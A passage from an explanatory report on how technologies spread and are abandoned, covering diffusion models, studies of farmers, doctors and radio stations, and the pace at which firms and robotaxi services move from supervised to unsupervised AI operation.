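which is the yearly rise in the log-odds of use. In the Bass model it equals q + p/s, so it falls as s grows. If people differ in how easily news reaches them, the best connected tend to adopt first, which makes it fall further. Young proved that it must fall under any mixture of such people, provided that some of them hear from outside sources. Since s(1 − s) also shrinks once s passes 50%, adoption under contagion cannot accelerate beyond that point.

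Social influence can break this limit. For example, 5 of 100 farmers might adopt regardless of what others do. Another 10 adopt once there are 5 users, 15 more once there are 15, 25 more once there are 30, and the last 45 once there are 55. The number of users rises from 5 to 15, 30, 55 and then 100, with the largest jump after the halfway point. But if the group of 10 had needed to see 6 users, diffusion would have stopped at 5%.

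Social learning can also accelerate past 50%. Suppose a farmer expects a fertiliser to add $4 an acre to his income before its cost, and gives this guess as much weight as five harvests. The fertiliser costs $10 an acre and really adds $16. After he has seen n typical harvests on other farms, his estimate is

(5 × 4 + 16n) / (5 + n).

It reaches $10 after five harvests. If the fertiliser really added only $13, he would need to see ten harvests. A farmer therefore needs less evidence to adopt a more profitable technique, as Griliches suggested for hybrid corn.

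In Young's model of learning, adoption depends on the total number of results so far, not just the number of current users. Growth always slows at first, because only optimists adopt before there is much evidence. It can speed up later as results accumulate and convince larger groups of doubters.

### Testing two similar curves

Young gives two formulas whose curves look almost the same. The first is a Bass model with p = 0.0025 and q = 0.75. The second is s′ = s^1.2 × (1 − s), starting from 1%. The table shows values calculated from them, treating each unit of time as a year.

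| Year | Share, first curve | Rise in log-odds over two years | Share, second curve | Rise in log-odds over two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.0% | 1.71 | 6.4% | 1.04 |
| 6 | 23.1% | 1.54 | 19.9% | 1.29 |
| 8 | 57.7% | 1.51 | 55.6% | 1.62 |
| 10 | 86.0% | 1.51 | 89.2% | 1.88 |
| 12 | 96.5% | 1.51 | 98.3% | 1.98 |

On the second curve, for example, the odds of use go from 0.068 in year 4 to 0.248 in year 6, so the log-odds rise by 1.29. The two curves are never much more than 3 percentage points apart in these years, but the rise in the log-odds shrinks towards 1.5 on the first curve and keeps growing on the second. Contagion of the kind Young analysed could not have produced the second curve.

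Young (2005), in *The Spread of Innovations through Social Learning*, applied a statistical test to Griliches's results on hybrid corn and found that learning by people with different initial beliefs explained the results considerably better than contagion did. This fits the persuasive role of neighbours in the Iowa interviews.

However, Young warns that analysing curves in this way is "not an identification strategy" and cannot replace data on individuals. His models also assume that people meet at random in a large population. In the earlier example, hybrid seed spread by contagion in two districts, six years later in one than in the other, and the log-odds of adoption rose by 1.0 a year in each. In their combined figures, the yearly rise is only 0.18 when half the farmers have adopted, and recovers to 0.89 when 90% have. Adoption also speeds up after the halfway point, as the second district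 catches up. A researcher with only the combined figures would wrongly reject contagion.

The corn data can also be interpreted in more than one way. In a 2006 version of his paper, Young mentions Dixon's 1980 finding that a Gompertz curve, which rises fastest at about 37% of its ceiling, fits the data better than a logistic curve. On a Gompertz curve, the log-odds rise by less each year, as they should under contagion.

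Ruling out contagion also does not establish that people learned from one another, since a probit model can fit almost any curve.

### Tetracycline and the salesmen

For decades, the best-known evidence of contagion between individuals came from a study of doctors. James Coleman, Elihu Katz and Herbert Menzel studied 125 doctors in four small Illinois cities who could prescribe tetracycline, an antibiotic launched in November 1953. They used prescription records to find out when each doctor first prescribed it, and asked the doctors to name the people they talked to and went to for advice. Their book *Medical Innovation* (1966) became a standard demonstration that innovations spread through social contacts.

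The book paid little attention to marketing. *Medical Innovation Revisited* (Van den Bulte and Lilien, 2001) found that Lederle, the first company to sell the drug, had budgeted for 105 mailings to every doctor in the United States in the first year. Lederle also sent salesmen to promote Achromycin, its brand of tetracycline. One of them recalled, "We swamped them with Achromycin." The original research had begun as an advertising study for Pfizer, a rival manufacturer. Coleman later said that he never saw the four cities.

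Van den Bulte and Lilien reanalysed 17 months of data on 121 of the doctors. They estimated how a doctor's odds of starting to prescribe in a given month depended on how many of the doctor's contacts, or of colleagues with similar contacts, had already started. Without advertising in the model, doctors with the greatest exposure had two to three times the odds of those with none, on all four measures of exposure.

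They then added the number of advertising pages in three medical journals, with the effect of each page fading by a quarter every month. None of the four contagion estimates remained statistically significant, and two became negative. In the version without contagion, going from no Lederle advertising to the highest level in the data multiplied the odds of adoption by about 3.5.

Advertising in this model was the same for every doctor in a given month, and it rose over time along with the number of contacts who prescribed the drug. The correlation between the two was 0.68 to 0.80, depending on how exposure was measured, so some of the effect attributed to advertising could have been contagion. Comparing doctors within the same month avoids this problem by holding the advertising measure constant. In that comparison, doctors with more prescribing contacts were not significantly more likely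 to start prescribing the drug, and two earlier reanalyses had found the same.

But some doctors did name colleagues as a source of information about the drug. Among 87 adopters, 52% named salesmen as their first source and 10% named colleagues. For their last source before adopting, 5% named salesmen and 28% named colleagues. Van den Bulte and Lilien acknowledge that their model does not separate hearing about a drug from evaluating it, so it could miss a moderate contagion effect on evaluation. Their reanalysis removes the evidence for contagion in this case but does not prove that there was none.

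Doctors also had little need of advice about tetracycline, because it was chemically similar to antibiotics they already used and they could soon see whether a patient got better. *Opinion Leadership and Social Contagion in New Product Diffusion* (Iyengar, 2011), a later study of another drug, did find contagion between doctors after allowing for marketing. Its strength depended partly on how heavily the earlier adopters used the drug. A summary by MSI, a marketing research institute, describes follow-up work that found evidence of both social pressure and learning about the drug's risks and benefits.

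### Shared causes and like-minded friends

The tetracycline study illustrates a shared cause. Van den Bulte and Lilien quote the sociologist Max Weber's example of people in a street who all put up their umbrellas when it starts to rain. Someone who recorded the umbrellas but not the rain might conclude that umbrella use had spread from person to person.

Friends can also behave alike because they were alike to begin with. Suppose half the farmers in a district are keen on new methods and half are cautious. In a given year, 60% of the keen farmers and 5% of the cautious ones adopt a new seed, and nobody influences anyone. If nine out of ten friendships are between farmers of the same type, a farmer whose friend adopts has a 51% chance of adopting too, compared with 24% for a farmer whose friend does not. Having a friend who adopts appears to double the chance of adoption, but the difference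 arises only because farmers tend to have friends of their own type.

Researchers can correct for some of these similarities by measuring wealth, soil or education, but they can't measure everything that friends have in common. Adoption dates don't solve the problem either, because a farmer who adopts soon after a neighbour may be reacting later to the same advertisement.

### Pineapple farmers in Ghana

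A better test is whether people respond to one another's results. *Learning About a New Technology* (Conley and Udry, 2008) studies farmers in southern Ghana who were moving from maize and cassava to pineapples for export to Europe. Pineapples needed much more fertiliser than the farmers were used to, and nobody knew quite how much to apply.

Conley and Udry asked each farmer whom he knew and talked to about farming, instead of assuming that he learned from everyone in his village. They also recorded the fertiliser and harvest on each plot. The farmers planted at different times and harvested about 30 weeks after applying fertiliser, so each learned of others' results on different dates. Conley and Udry could therefore check whether a farmer changed his methods after a contact's profits turned out better or worse than expected for the growing conditions.

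Farmers did respond in this way. They were more likely to change the amount of fertiliser they used if contacts who used a similar amount had disappointing profits. When contacts did surprisingly well with a different amount, farmers adjusted their own use in that direction. Newcomers to pineapples reacted much more strongly than experienced growers. Farmers also paid more attention to news from veteran growers and from people about as wealthy as themselves.

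This design helps to separate learning from contagion and social influence, because farmers respond to results and not just to the number of users. A shared preference for fertiliser among friends would not explain why a farmer cuts back after a friend does well with less. Bad weather or pests could still affect neighbouring farms at the same time, so Conley and Udry allowed for changes in fertiliser use on nearby farms, whether or not the farmers talked to each other. They also applied the method to maize and cassava, which farmers already knew how to grow, and found no sign of learning. A false effect created by shared conditions should probably have appeared in those crops too.

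The study's main evidence is about how farmers used a new technique, not why they first took up pineapples. Learning from neighbours also matters more in some places than in others. Conley and Udry cite an experiment in western Kenya in which researchers gave a random group of farmers information about the profitability of fertiliser. Information from neighbours, or even from a farmer's own experience, had very little influence on decisions there. Tjernström (2017), in *Learning from Others in Heterogeneous Environments*, found in other Kenyan villages that differences in soil quality affected farmers' ability to learn from each other's trials. A good harvest on one kind of soil may not predict results on another.

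### Why early data forecast badly

The causes of diffusion are hard to infer even from a complete curve, and if the curve is incomplete, its ceiling is also uncertain. The next table shows two logistic curves that start at 1%, one with a ceiling of 100% and a slope of 0.50, and the other with a ceiling of 30% and a slope of 0.54.

| Year | Ceiling 100% | Ceiling 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
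| 1 | 1.6% | 1.7% |
| 2 | 2.7% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| 4 | 6.9% | 6.9% |
| 6 | 16.9% | 14.1% |
| 10 | 60.0% | 26.6% |
| 15 | 94.8% | 29.7% |

For the first four years, the curves stay within 0.2 percentage points of each other. When 4% of firms use a technique, a random survey of 1,000 firms has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so it could not tell the curves apart. By year 10, one forecast is more than twice the other. The curves separate clearly only when the lower one is near half its ceiling, and even then a forecaster has to assume that diffusion is logistic.

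Trajtenberg and Yitzhaki argue in *The Diffusion of Innovations* that that assumption can cause large errors. They propose measuring the speed of diffusion by the average gap between the adoption dates of two randomly chosen users. If three firms adopt in years 0, 2 and 10, the gaps are 2, 8 and 10 years, and the average is 6.7. This measure requires no formula for the curve, but the data lack the last adopters until diffusion is complete.

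A wrong ceiling also makes the test for contagion unreliable. Suppose the 100% curve in the table is correct, but a researcher assumes a ceiling of 30%. The calculated annual rise in the log-odds then increases from 0.52 in the first year to 0.65 in the fifth, instead of staying at 0.50. The researcher would reject contagion only because the assumed ceiling was too low.

More years of data would eventually show where the ceiling is, but usually too late to be useful for a forecast. Evidence from outside the adoption curve can help earlier. For example, a survey of non-users could show how many have work that the technique can do, and at what price they would profit from switching. This would give the ceiling only for the present version of the technique, since a better or cheaper one may suit firms that have no use for it now.

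## Discontinuance: when adopters give a technology up

Some people who don't use a technique once adopted it and then gave it up, which is called discontinuance. Epidemic and probit models mostly leave this out, so their share of users can rise or level off but rarely falls.

Users give up a technique through replacement, disappointment or withdrawal. Replacement means switching to something better, as when a farmer drops one hybrid for a newer one. Disappointed users go back to the old method because the new one costs too much, works badly or causes too much trouble. Withdrawal happens when an accident or new evidence of harm leads a regulator, the supplier or the users to end a technique's use. It can affect users who were satisfied, and it may end once the maker corrects the fault.

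### The missing failures

Researchers have paid little attention to discontinuance. Jorissen (1969), in *Discontinuance of Innovations by Farmers in Minas Gerais, Brazil*, counted about 1,700 diffusion studies, of which only about eight focused on it. One reason is that agencies promoting new farming methods cared mainly about getting farmers to adopt them. Another is that surveys often ask only when someone first used a technique. If 60 of 100 farmers have adopted a new feed and 20 of them have since dropped it, such a survey shows 60% adoption when only 40% of farmers still use the feed.

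Ignoring discontinuance also biases the choice of techniques to study, since averages such as Grübler's leave out techniques that never took over. If firms try ten new machines, give up six within a few years and keep four that take over in 15 years on average, a historian who studies only those four will report 15 years, even though most of the machines never took over.

Failed innovations might not look different from successful ones at first. Greve and Seidel (2015), in *The Thin Red Line Between Success and Failure*, argue that both spread between firms in similar ways, and that early chance events, as well as quality, help determine which succeed.

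### A model in which users leave

To include discontinuance in the contagion equation, suppose that users give up the technique at a yearly rate d and can adopt it again later. Then

ds/dt = b s(1 − s) − d s.

The share stops changing when b(1 − s) = d, so its long-run level is

s* = 1 − d/b.

If b = 0.5 and d = 0.1, the share of the population using the technology levels off at 80%. Diffusion then looks finished because the 8% of the population who still adopt the technology each year replace the 8% who give it up.

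Below that level, the share follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1 − d/b and a slope of b − d. In this example the slope is 0.4 and the takeover time is 11 years, compared with 8.8 if nobody left. The curve would look the same if nobody ever left but a fifth of the population had no use for the technique.

While the technique is still rare, each user persuades about b/d other people before giving it up. That is five people when d = 0.1 but only one when d = 0.5, which isn't enough to sustain growth, so the long-run share is then zero. The decline can be slow. If d rose to 0.5 when 80% of people used the technique, 16% would still use it ten years later.

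A serious failure might raise d suddenly. The table compares a two-year scare with two permanent changes, starting from a share of 80% and holding b at 0.5.

| Years after the failure | d is 0.5 for two years, then 0.1 again | d rises to 0.25 for good | d rises to 0.5 for good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 1 | 57% | 71% | 57% |
| 2 | 44% | 65% | 44% |
| 4 | 59% | 58% | 31% |
| 8 | 75% | 53% | 19% |

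After the two-year scare, the share takes about six more years to return to 75%, because former users come back only as fast as current users persuade them. For the first two years, nobody could tell from the share alone whether the loss was temporary. The model also assumes that people who leave are as easy to persuade as those who never tried the technique. If people who left never came back, use would eventually die out at any positive d, unless new people kept joining the population.

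### Who gives innovations up

The best early evidence comes from farmers. Bishop and Coughenour (1964), in *Discontinuance of Farm Innovations*, studied 79 farmers across Ohio and thirteen recommended practices. Between 1957 and 1963, about half of the farmers gave up at least one practice. In all, they dropped 60 of roughly 450 adoptions, or 13%, not counting cases in which a farmer had stopped raising the animal or crop concerned. The rate varied greatly between practices:

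| Practice | Farmers who adopted it | Farmers who gave it up | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stilbestrol, a hormone, in cattle feed | 11 | 6 | 55% |
| Nitrogen fertiliser beside rows of corn | 26 | 9 | 35% |
| Soil testing | 61 | 10 | 16% |
| Weedkiller (2,4-D) on corn | 65 | 6 | 9% |
| Rat poison | 65 | 3 | 5% |
| Self-unloading wagon | 46 | 1 | 2% |

Five practices accounted for 47 of the 60 cases. Farmers decided each season whether to use them, and the decision could depend on cash, credit and which field they were planting. Bishop and Coughenour therefore think many of these farmers had skipped a year rather than rejected the practice. Only one farmer had given up a self-unloading wagon. Once a farmer has paid for a wagon, it costs little to keep using it, which is also why steelmakers kept their open hearths.

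In the same study, about seven in ten of the earliest adopters had dropped at least one practice, compared with half of the latest adopters, whom researchers call laggards. But the earliest adopters had taken up many more practices, and laggards gave up more than twice as large a share of what they had adopted.

Jorissen reports a similar pattern among 107 farmers in Mississippi over three years. Those who began with nine to eleven of twelve recommended practices dropped 4% of them, while those who began with one or two dropped 53%. These percentages exaggerate the contrast, because they correspond to an average of 0.4 practices per farmer in the first group and 0.8 in the second. Recording errors could also create some of the pattern. If an interviewer overlooked several of a farmer's practices, the farmer would appear both to have adopted later and to have dropped a larger share.

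In a study of 1,307 Brazilian farmers, Jorissen found that those with high rates of discontinuance tended to be laggards who got their information locally and had little influence on their neighbours. He presumed that they had given practices up because they were disappointed with them, rather than to replace them with others. Poorer farmers may also have given up a good practice because they could no longer afford it.

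People who discontinue a technology are not necessarily slow to learn. No farmer should have been using the stilbestrol that the six Ohio farmers dropped from their cattle feed, whatever their reasons. American regulators later banned its use in cattle feed because of the danger to human health.

Discontinuance can also be as common as adoption. In the model, adoptions and discontinuances become equal when a technique reaches its long-run share. In a Wisconsin study that Jorissen cites, farmers adopted seven practices 216 times over five years and gave them up 255 times. A survey that recorded only adoptions would have shown these practices spreading while their use was falling.

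### When abandonment spreads

Users may also give up a technique because others have. Suppose that d is not constant but equals c(1 − s), so that users are more likely to leave as non-users become more common. The equation becomes

ds/dt = (b − c)s(1 − s).

If c is larger than b, the technique disappears along a logistic curve, the mirror image of its rise. When c exceeds b by 0.5, the technique's share falls from 90% to 10% in 8.8 years.

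Greve (1995), in *Jumping Ship*, studied why American radio stations abandoned the "easy listening" format. Larsen, in a summary also called *Jumping Ship*, reports that 286 stations in the twelve states Greve studied used the format in 1984, and that 90% of them had dropped it by 1993. Poor results do not seem to explain this. Larsen reports that the stations had no problems serious enough to justify so drastic a change, and Edison Research (2005), a firm that studies radio audiences, recalls that owners dropped the format despite respectable ratings.

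Competition does not explain the abandonment well either. As stations left, the remaining stations had fewer rivals for the same listeners, so the departures should have slowed, but they didn't. Greve concluded that abandonment was contagious. Managers could not know how well either format would do, so they looked to other stations for clues, especially stations they could observe easily. The change spread from city to city through corporate links.

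According to Larsen, a station was 14 times more likely to abandon the format if another station with the same owner had done so. This may overstate the effect of imitation, since an owner can decide to change several stations at once and carry out the decision in stages. Larsen gives a figure of 1,800 times for stations that were in contact through a shared market but had no formal ties. That is too large to take literally, because the format lost an average of about 23% of its remaining stations each year, and at that rate the likelihood of leaving could not have differed so much between ordinary stations. The figure probably reflects the scale on which Greve measured contact.

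A shared cause could also have produced some of the pattern, as advertising did in the tetracycline study. If advertisers throughout the country began to prefer younger listeners, many owners would have dropped the format at about the same time without copying anyone.

Imitation can lead people to adopt something and later regret it. Rao, Greve and Davis (2001), in *Fool's Gold*, studied when Wall Street analysts began and stopped covering companies listed on the NASDAQ stock exchange. Analysts were more likely to start covering a company when others had recently done so. Because a company's popularity made it look better than it was, those who followed the crowd tended to overestimate its future profits and were then more likely to drop it.

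Later adopters do not always repeat such mistakes. In a study of an innovation that disappointed its users, Greve (2011) found that firms copied other firms' decisions to adopt, but avoided the innovation once those firms began to use it or gave it up. Evidence from use can therefore stop a fashion, but only after some firms have tried the innovation at their own expense. Abrahamson (1991), in *Managerial Fads and Fashions*, argues that processes that spread efficient innovations may coexist with processes that spread inefficient ones.

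### Factories that removed their robots

General Motors spent tens of billions of dollars on new plants and equipment in the 1980s, much of it to automate work. Its Detroit-Hamtramck factory, which opened in 1985, became notorious for early breakdowns, including painting robots that sprayed each other. The company's joint venture with Toyota in Fremont, California, used much less automation but was more productive than most of its other factories. The main difference was how Fremont organised work, so the robots had been a poor substitute for reorganising it.

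General Motors scaled back its plans for robots, but its return to human workers was permanent only in some tasks. Robots became standard in painting and welding throughout the car industry once the equipment improved. People still did most of the final assembly, where they fit cables, trim and other parts that bend or vary. A count of factories with robots would not have shown that the company had cut back.

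Tesla repeated some of this experience in the same Fremont factory, which it had bought in 2010. It planned to make 5,000 Model 3 cars a week by the end of 2017, but made only about 2,400 in the entire last quarter of that year. In April 2018 its chief executive, Elon Musk, said that excessive automation had been a mistake. Tesla removed a complex network of conveyor belts, then built another assembly line in a large tent, with simpler equipment and more manual work. It made 5,000 Model 3s in the last week of June. The tent also added capacity, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from replacing machines with people.

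A robot at Tesla's battery factory kept failing to pick up fibreglass mats and place them on the batteries. When engineers found that the mats made no useful difference, the company got rid of both the mats and the robot. For other battery work, Tesla temporarily used people while its German automation subsidiary built a redesigned automatic line. In that case Tesla had given up a particular machine but still aimed to automate the job.

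### AI projects, customer service and driverless cars

Figures on abandoned AI projects often don't measure discontinuance. In a 2025 survey by S&P Global Market Intelligence, 42% of companies said they had abandoned most of their AI initiatives before production, up from 17% a year earlier. These abandoned projects were trials that never entered regular use. A company that ran ten trials and kept three would be among the 42%, though it may use more AI than a company that tried one project and kept it. The increase could therefore reflect worse results, more trials or both.

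Klarna, a Swedish payments company, did put its system into regular use. It announced in February 2024 that an AI assistant was handling two thirds of its customer-service chats and doing the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that too much emphasis on cost had lowered quality, and that the company would recruit people so that customers could always speak to a person. Klarna reversed part of its staffing policy but kept the assistant.

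Cruise, a driverless taxi company that General Motors controlled, withdrew its service after an accident. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her and then dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended the company's permits for driverless operation on 24 October. Officials said this was partly because Cruise had withheld information about the accident. Two days after the suspension, Cruise stopped driverless operations throughout the United States.

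In 2024 Cruise resumed testing in several cities with a person behind the wheel, but it did not resume its unsupervised service. The accident had started the withdrawal, and cost helped make it permanent. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, citing the time and money it would need and growing competition.

After Cruise withdrew, its main competitor, Waymo, continued to run driverless taxis in San Francisco and opened the service there to the general public in June 2024.

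## How soon unsupervised AI operation could replace supervised operation

A company can use AI every day for years without letting it act unsupervised. Figures on the spread of AI measure at least four things: who has access to it, how many firms use it, how much of their work it does, and how much of that work it does without anyone approving or monitoring it. Access is already high, but the share of work done unsupervised is probably low and is rarely measured.

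### From access to unsupervised work

Many AI tools cost little or nothing and run on any computer with an internet connection, so most office workers in rich countries can already get them. According to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, in May 2026 62% of Americans used generative AI, which produces text, images or code. Only a quarter of these users, or roughly 15% of the population, used it every day.

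The main source on AI use by American firms is a survey that the Census Bureau runs every two weeks. Until November 2025 it asked whether a firm used AI in "producing goods or services". It now asks about "any of its business functions", as the Federal Reserve (2026) explains. A bakery that used a chatbot only to write job advertisements could have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one.

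The U.S. Census Bureau changed the wording of its survey question on AI use, which accounts for most of the jump between the old and new series. Under the old question, the share of firms using AI had reached only 7% to 13% by September 2025, depending on firm size, as Willison (2026) shows in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. Under the new question, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) found in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* that 18% of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026.

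The 18% also counts every firm equally, regardless of size. Weighted by employment, the share was 32%. Use has grown since then. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart of the Census data by the consultancy Kent Applied, shows the share of firms using AI rising from 17.3% in early November 2025 to 24.6% around the end of September 2026. In Willison's chart, which averages six surveys, the latest figure is 40.7% for firms with at least 250 employees and 23.8% for those with 20 to 49.

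Most of these firms use AI narrowly. Bonney and colleagues found that 57% of users had it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. Two thirds used it to help people with their tasks, and only 2% had cut jobs because of it. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that 86% of 2,473 graduates of a Goldman Sachs programme for small businesses used AI, but only 18% of those users had fully integrated it into their core operations. These owners had chosen to take a business course, so they don't represent small firms in general.

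No good national figure exists for the share of work that AI does. The nearest substitute is time spent using AI, such as the 1.5 hours a week that executives reported to Yotzov and colleagues. But hours of use mostly capture supervised work. Suppose a clerk spends two hours a week checking invoices that an AI system has processed. If the firm drops the checks, the clerk's hours of AI use fall to zero while the system does the same work. Unsupervised operation could therefore spread while surveys of workers' time show no growth in AI use.

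### How programmers supervise AI agents

The best data on supervision come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Its programming product, Claude Code, is an AI agent, a system that can take actions such as editing files and running commands. Originally, a person had to approve each action by default, but users could choose to approve everything automatically.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares users by experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions behind them used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. Among those with around 750, the figure was over 40%. Interruptions rose too, from 5% of turns among new users to about 9% among experienced ones. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent, from an instruction until it stops.)

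Experienced users therefore seem to switch from approving actions in advance to watching and stepping in. A session with automatic approval may still be supervised, so the 40% doesn't measure unsupervised work.

It also compares people at different levels of experience, so it isn't a rate of change over time. Those who stay for 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start. Even if every user supervises less with experience, an influx of beginners can raise the average level of supervision, just as new adopters can lower the average depth of use among firms. This effect could be large, because the number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February 2026.

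Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. Claude classified the actions, and judged that about 73% had a person involved in some way and 0.8% were irreversible. The remaining 27% is a rough upper limit on the share of unsupervised actions in this sample, since people may have reviewed some of the results later without Anthropic being able to see it. Nearly half the actions were in software engineering, where people can often test the work and undo mistakes, so the share for other kinds of work could be quite different.

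From 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans let an automated check approve or block each action by default, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In October it announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps. Anthropic argues that approval had become a habit, because users accepted 97% of permission requests, and that a quarter of interactive sessions already started with the permission checks switched off. The high acceptance rate could also mean that nearly all the requests were harmless, and Anthropic benefits when its agents run for longer. But the change shows that a supplier can remove a step of human approval for a large group of users on a single day, which has no equivalent in the diffusion models in earlier sections.

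### Robotaxis

Driverless taxis have the longest public record of AI working without a person in direct control. Waymo (2017) announced in November 2017 that some of its cars were driving on public roads near Phoenix with nobody in the driver's seat. The company did not open a driverless service to the public there until October 2020, almost three years later.

Waymo's paid rides later grew much faster, from 50,000 a week in May 2024 to 500,000 in March 2026, doubling about every six and a half months (Oh, 2026). Removing the driver took years in the first city but months in later ones. In July 2026 the company announced that it was going driverless in four more cities, and it had tested in several of them with safety drivers for months, according to Electrek.

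By October 2026 Waymo had 4,000 cars in 15 American cities, according to Ramirez's *Waymo plans to quintuple fleet to 20,000, Semafor reports*. The company reportedly planned to have 8,000 by the end of the year and 20,000 a year later. To reach 8,000, it would have to double its fleet in about ten weeks, after growing it by at most a third in the previous ten months.

Setbacks have also interrupted growth. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that Waymo kept its cars off freeways for more than two months in mid-2026. Its California rides fell 3% from the second quarter to the third, though September was a record month.

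Remote staff still helped Waymo's cars in California about 162,000 times in the third quarter, or roughly four times per hundred rides. Most of the driving counts as unsupervised because staff answer requests for help rather than watch every trip. But requests per mile did not fall between the two quarters, so the need for staff grew with the distance driven.

Tesla's robotaxis show how permit rules can delay unsupervised operation. The company launched its service in Austin in June 2025 with a safety monitor in each car. Fourteen months later, Bonk (2026), in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*, reported that the whole Austin fleet appeared to be running without monitors. By September Tesla had also removed monitors from most of its operations elsewhere, but they remained in the San Francisco Bay Area because of California's permit rules, according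 to Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* (2026). California requires each company to qualify separately for unsupervised operation, and Waymo has the permits to run without drivers in the Bay Area.

### What the Census figures imply

The Census share rose from about 18% at the end of 2025 to about 22% eight months later. The log-odds of use therefore rose by 0.25, from −1.52 to −1.27, which is a slope of 0.38 a year. If the share follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, the takeover time is about 12 years. The table gives the takeover time under other assumptions.

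| Rise in the share of firms | Ceiling | Slope b | Takeover time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18% to 22% in 8 months | 100% | 0.38 | 11.7 years |
| 18% to 22% in 8 months | 50% | 0.50 | 8.8 years |
| 19% to 21% in 8 months | 100% | 0.19 | 23.4 years |
| 17% to 23% in 8 months | 100% | 0.57 | 7.8 years |
| 17.3% to 24.6% in 46 weeks | 100% | 0.50 | 8.7 years |
| 17.3% to 24.6% in 46 weeks | 50% | 0.69 | 6.4 years |

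An error of one percentage point at each end could put the takeover time anywhere from 8 to 23 years. The survey goes to 200,000 businesses each time, so its sampling error is probably smaller than that. But the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that use fluctuated between 17% and 20% from December to early May. The newest figures suggest a faster rise than the eight-month comparison does, but they may not be strictly comparable either, because Kent Applied marks a rewording of the question on its chart.

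The older question gives a different estimate of how many firms use AI, but a fairly similar estimate of how fast that number is growing. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, reports that the share of firms using AI on this older measure grew by 68% in the year to September 2025, which implies a slope of at least 0.52 whatever the ceiling.

Firms' own forecasts give a little evidence about the ceiling on adoption. In late 2025, over 20% expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were using it in the second quarter of 2026, according to TechInformed (2026). Executives in seven countries expect little further adoption over the next three years. The Stanford lab reports that, on net, only 4% of firms expect to move from using no AI to using some in that time. Executives could easily be wrong, but their forecasts are a reason to take a ceiling below 100%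 seriously.

Whichever slope is right, it shows how quickly firms will adopt AI, not when they will stop supervising it, because a firm counts as a user however much human checking it keeps. Rapid adoption could temporarily lower the unsupervised share of AI work, since new users tend to be the most careful.

### Which causes of delay apply

Old equipment delays unsupervised AI much less than it delayed oxygen furnaces, because offices can usually adopt it without replacing their computers. Taxi companies, however, need new cars, and Waymo borrowed $5 billion in October 2026 to expand.

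Distribution is also easier. Seed companies had to breed a hybrid for each region and send salesmen to farms, whereas Anthropic could change a setting for its customers at once, but it kept the new mode optional at first for large organisations to give their administrators time to review it.

Falling prices give users little reason to delay adopting AI, because they usually pay by the month or by usage. Someone who subscribes today loses nothing if the price halves next year. The sums are often small too. In The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026), 73% of the business owners who used AI had free tools or spent less than $100 a month. Waiting makes sense only if a firm must also spend heavily on retraining or custom software that a later model would make useless.

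Reorganisation is harder to avoid. Like telephone operators before them, people who check an AI system's work often have other duties, such as spotting unusual cases and explaining decisions to customers. A firm that removes the checker has to assign those duties to someone else and decide which actions the system may take alone. Few small firms seem ready for this. About 74% of the AI users in the Goldman Sachs survey had no formal policy on how employees should use AI.

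#### Rare failures

The most stubborn obstacle may be proving that a system is safe enough. Let c be the cost of having a person check one action, p the chance of a serious error, L the loss from such an error, and q the fraction of serious errors that the person would catch. Dropping the check saves money only if

c > pqL.

Suppose a check costs $2, a serious error costs $50,000 and the checker would catch half of these errors. The firm should then stop checking if fewer than one action in 12,500 contains a serious error. To be 95% confident that the rate is that low, it needs to observe about three times as many actions, or 37,500, with no serious errors, because the chance of such a run would be about 5% if the true rate were one in 12,500. This would take just over a year for a firm that performs 100 such actions a day, and more than ten years for one that performs ten a day.

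Large users can therefore justify dropping supervision much earlier than small ones. A supplier can shorten the wait by pooling evidence from many customers, but only if their work is similar. Frequent improvement can lengthen the wait, because evidence about last year's model may not apply to this year's. Careless checking shortens it, because if people approve everything without reading it, q is close to zero and the check isn't worth paying for at any error rate.

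Liability raises L. When an employee approves a payment that turns out to be fraudulent, a bank knows whom to hold responsible and probably how its insurance applies. If nobody approved it, the bank and its software supplier may have to settle the question in court. Until courts have decided some of these cases, a cautious firm will assume that L is high and keep its checkers.

Regulation can stop unsupervised operation or make a company start again with supervision in each place. Baidu's driverless taxis had covered more than 220 million kilometres by May 2026, mostly in China. Yet when the company began testing in London in July, it put safety operators in the cars. Baidu (2026) says public rides there, planned for 2027, depend on approval.

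### The cases for slow and fast diffusion

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, make the best-known case for slow diffusion in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between improving AI methods, turning them into useful products, and organisations learning to use those products. They expect the last step to take decades, as it did when factories adopted electricity, because it depends on how quickly people and institutions change. Safety requirements slow it further where mistakes are dangerous. They also expect many jobs to shift towards controlling AI, because a system that a firm can't control is a poor commercial product.

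The coding data fit this view poorly. Programmers reduced step-by-step approval after a few hundred sessions, and a supplier then made reduced approval standard for many of them. Waymo's growth also shows that a safety-critical service can expand tenfold in under two years once it works. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that programming is the easiest case, since mistakes there take little effort to find and undo, and that Waymo's growth followed many years of development. They could add that the experienced programmers were still watching the AI as it worked.

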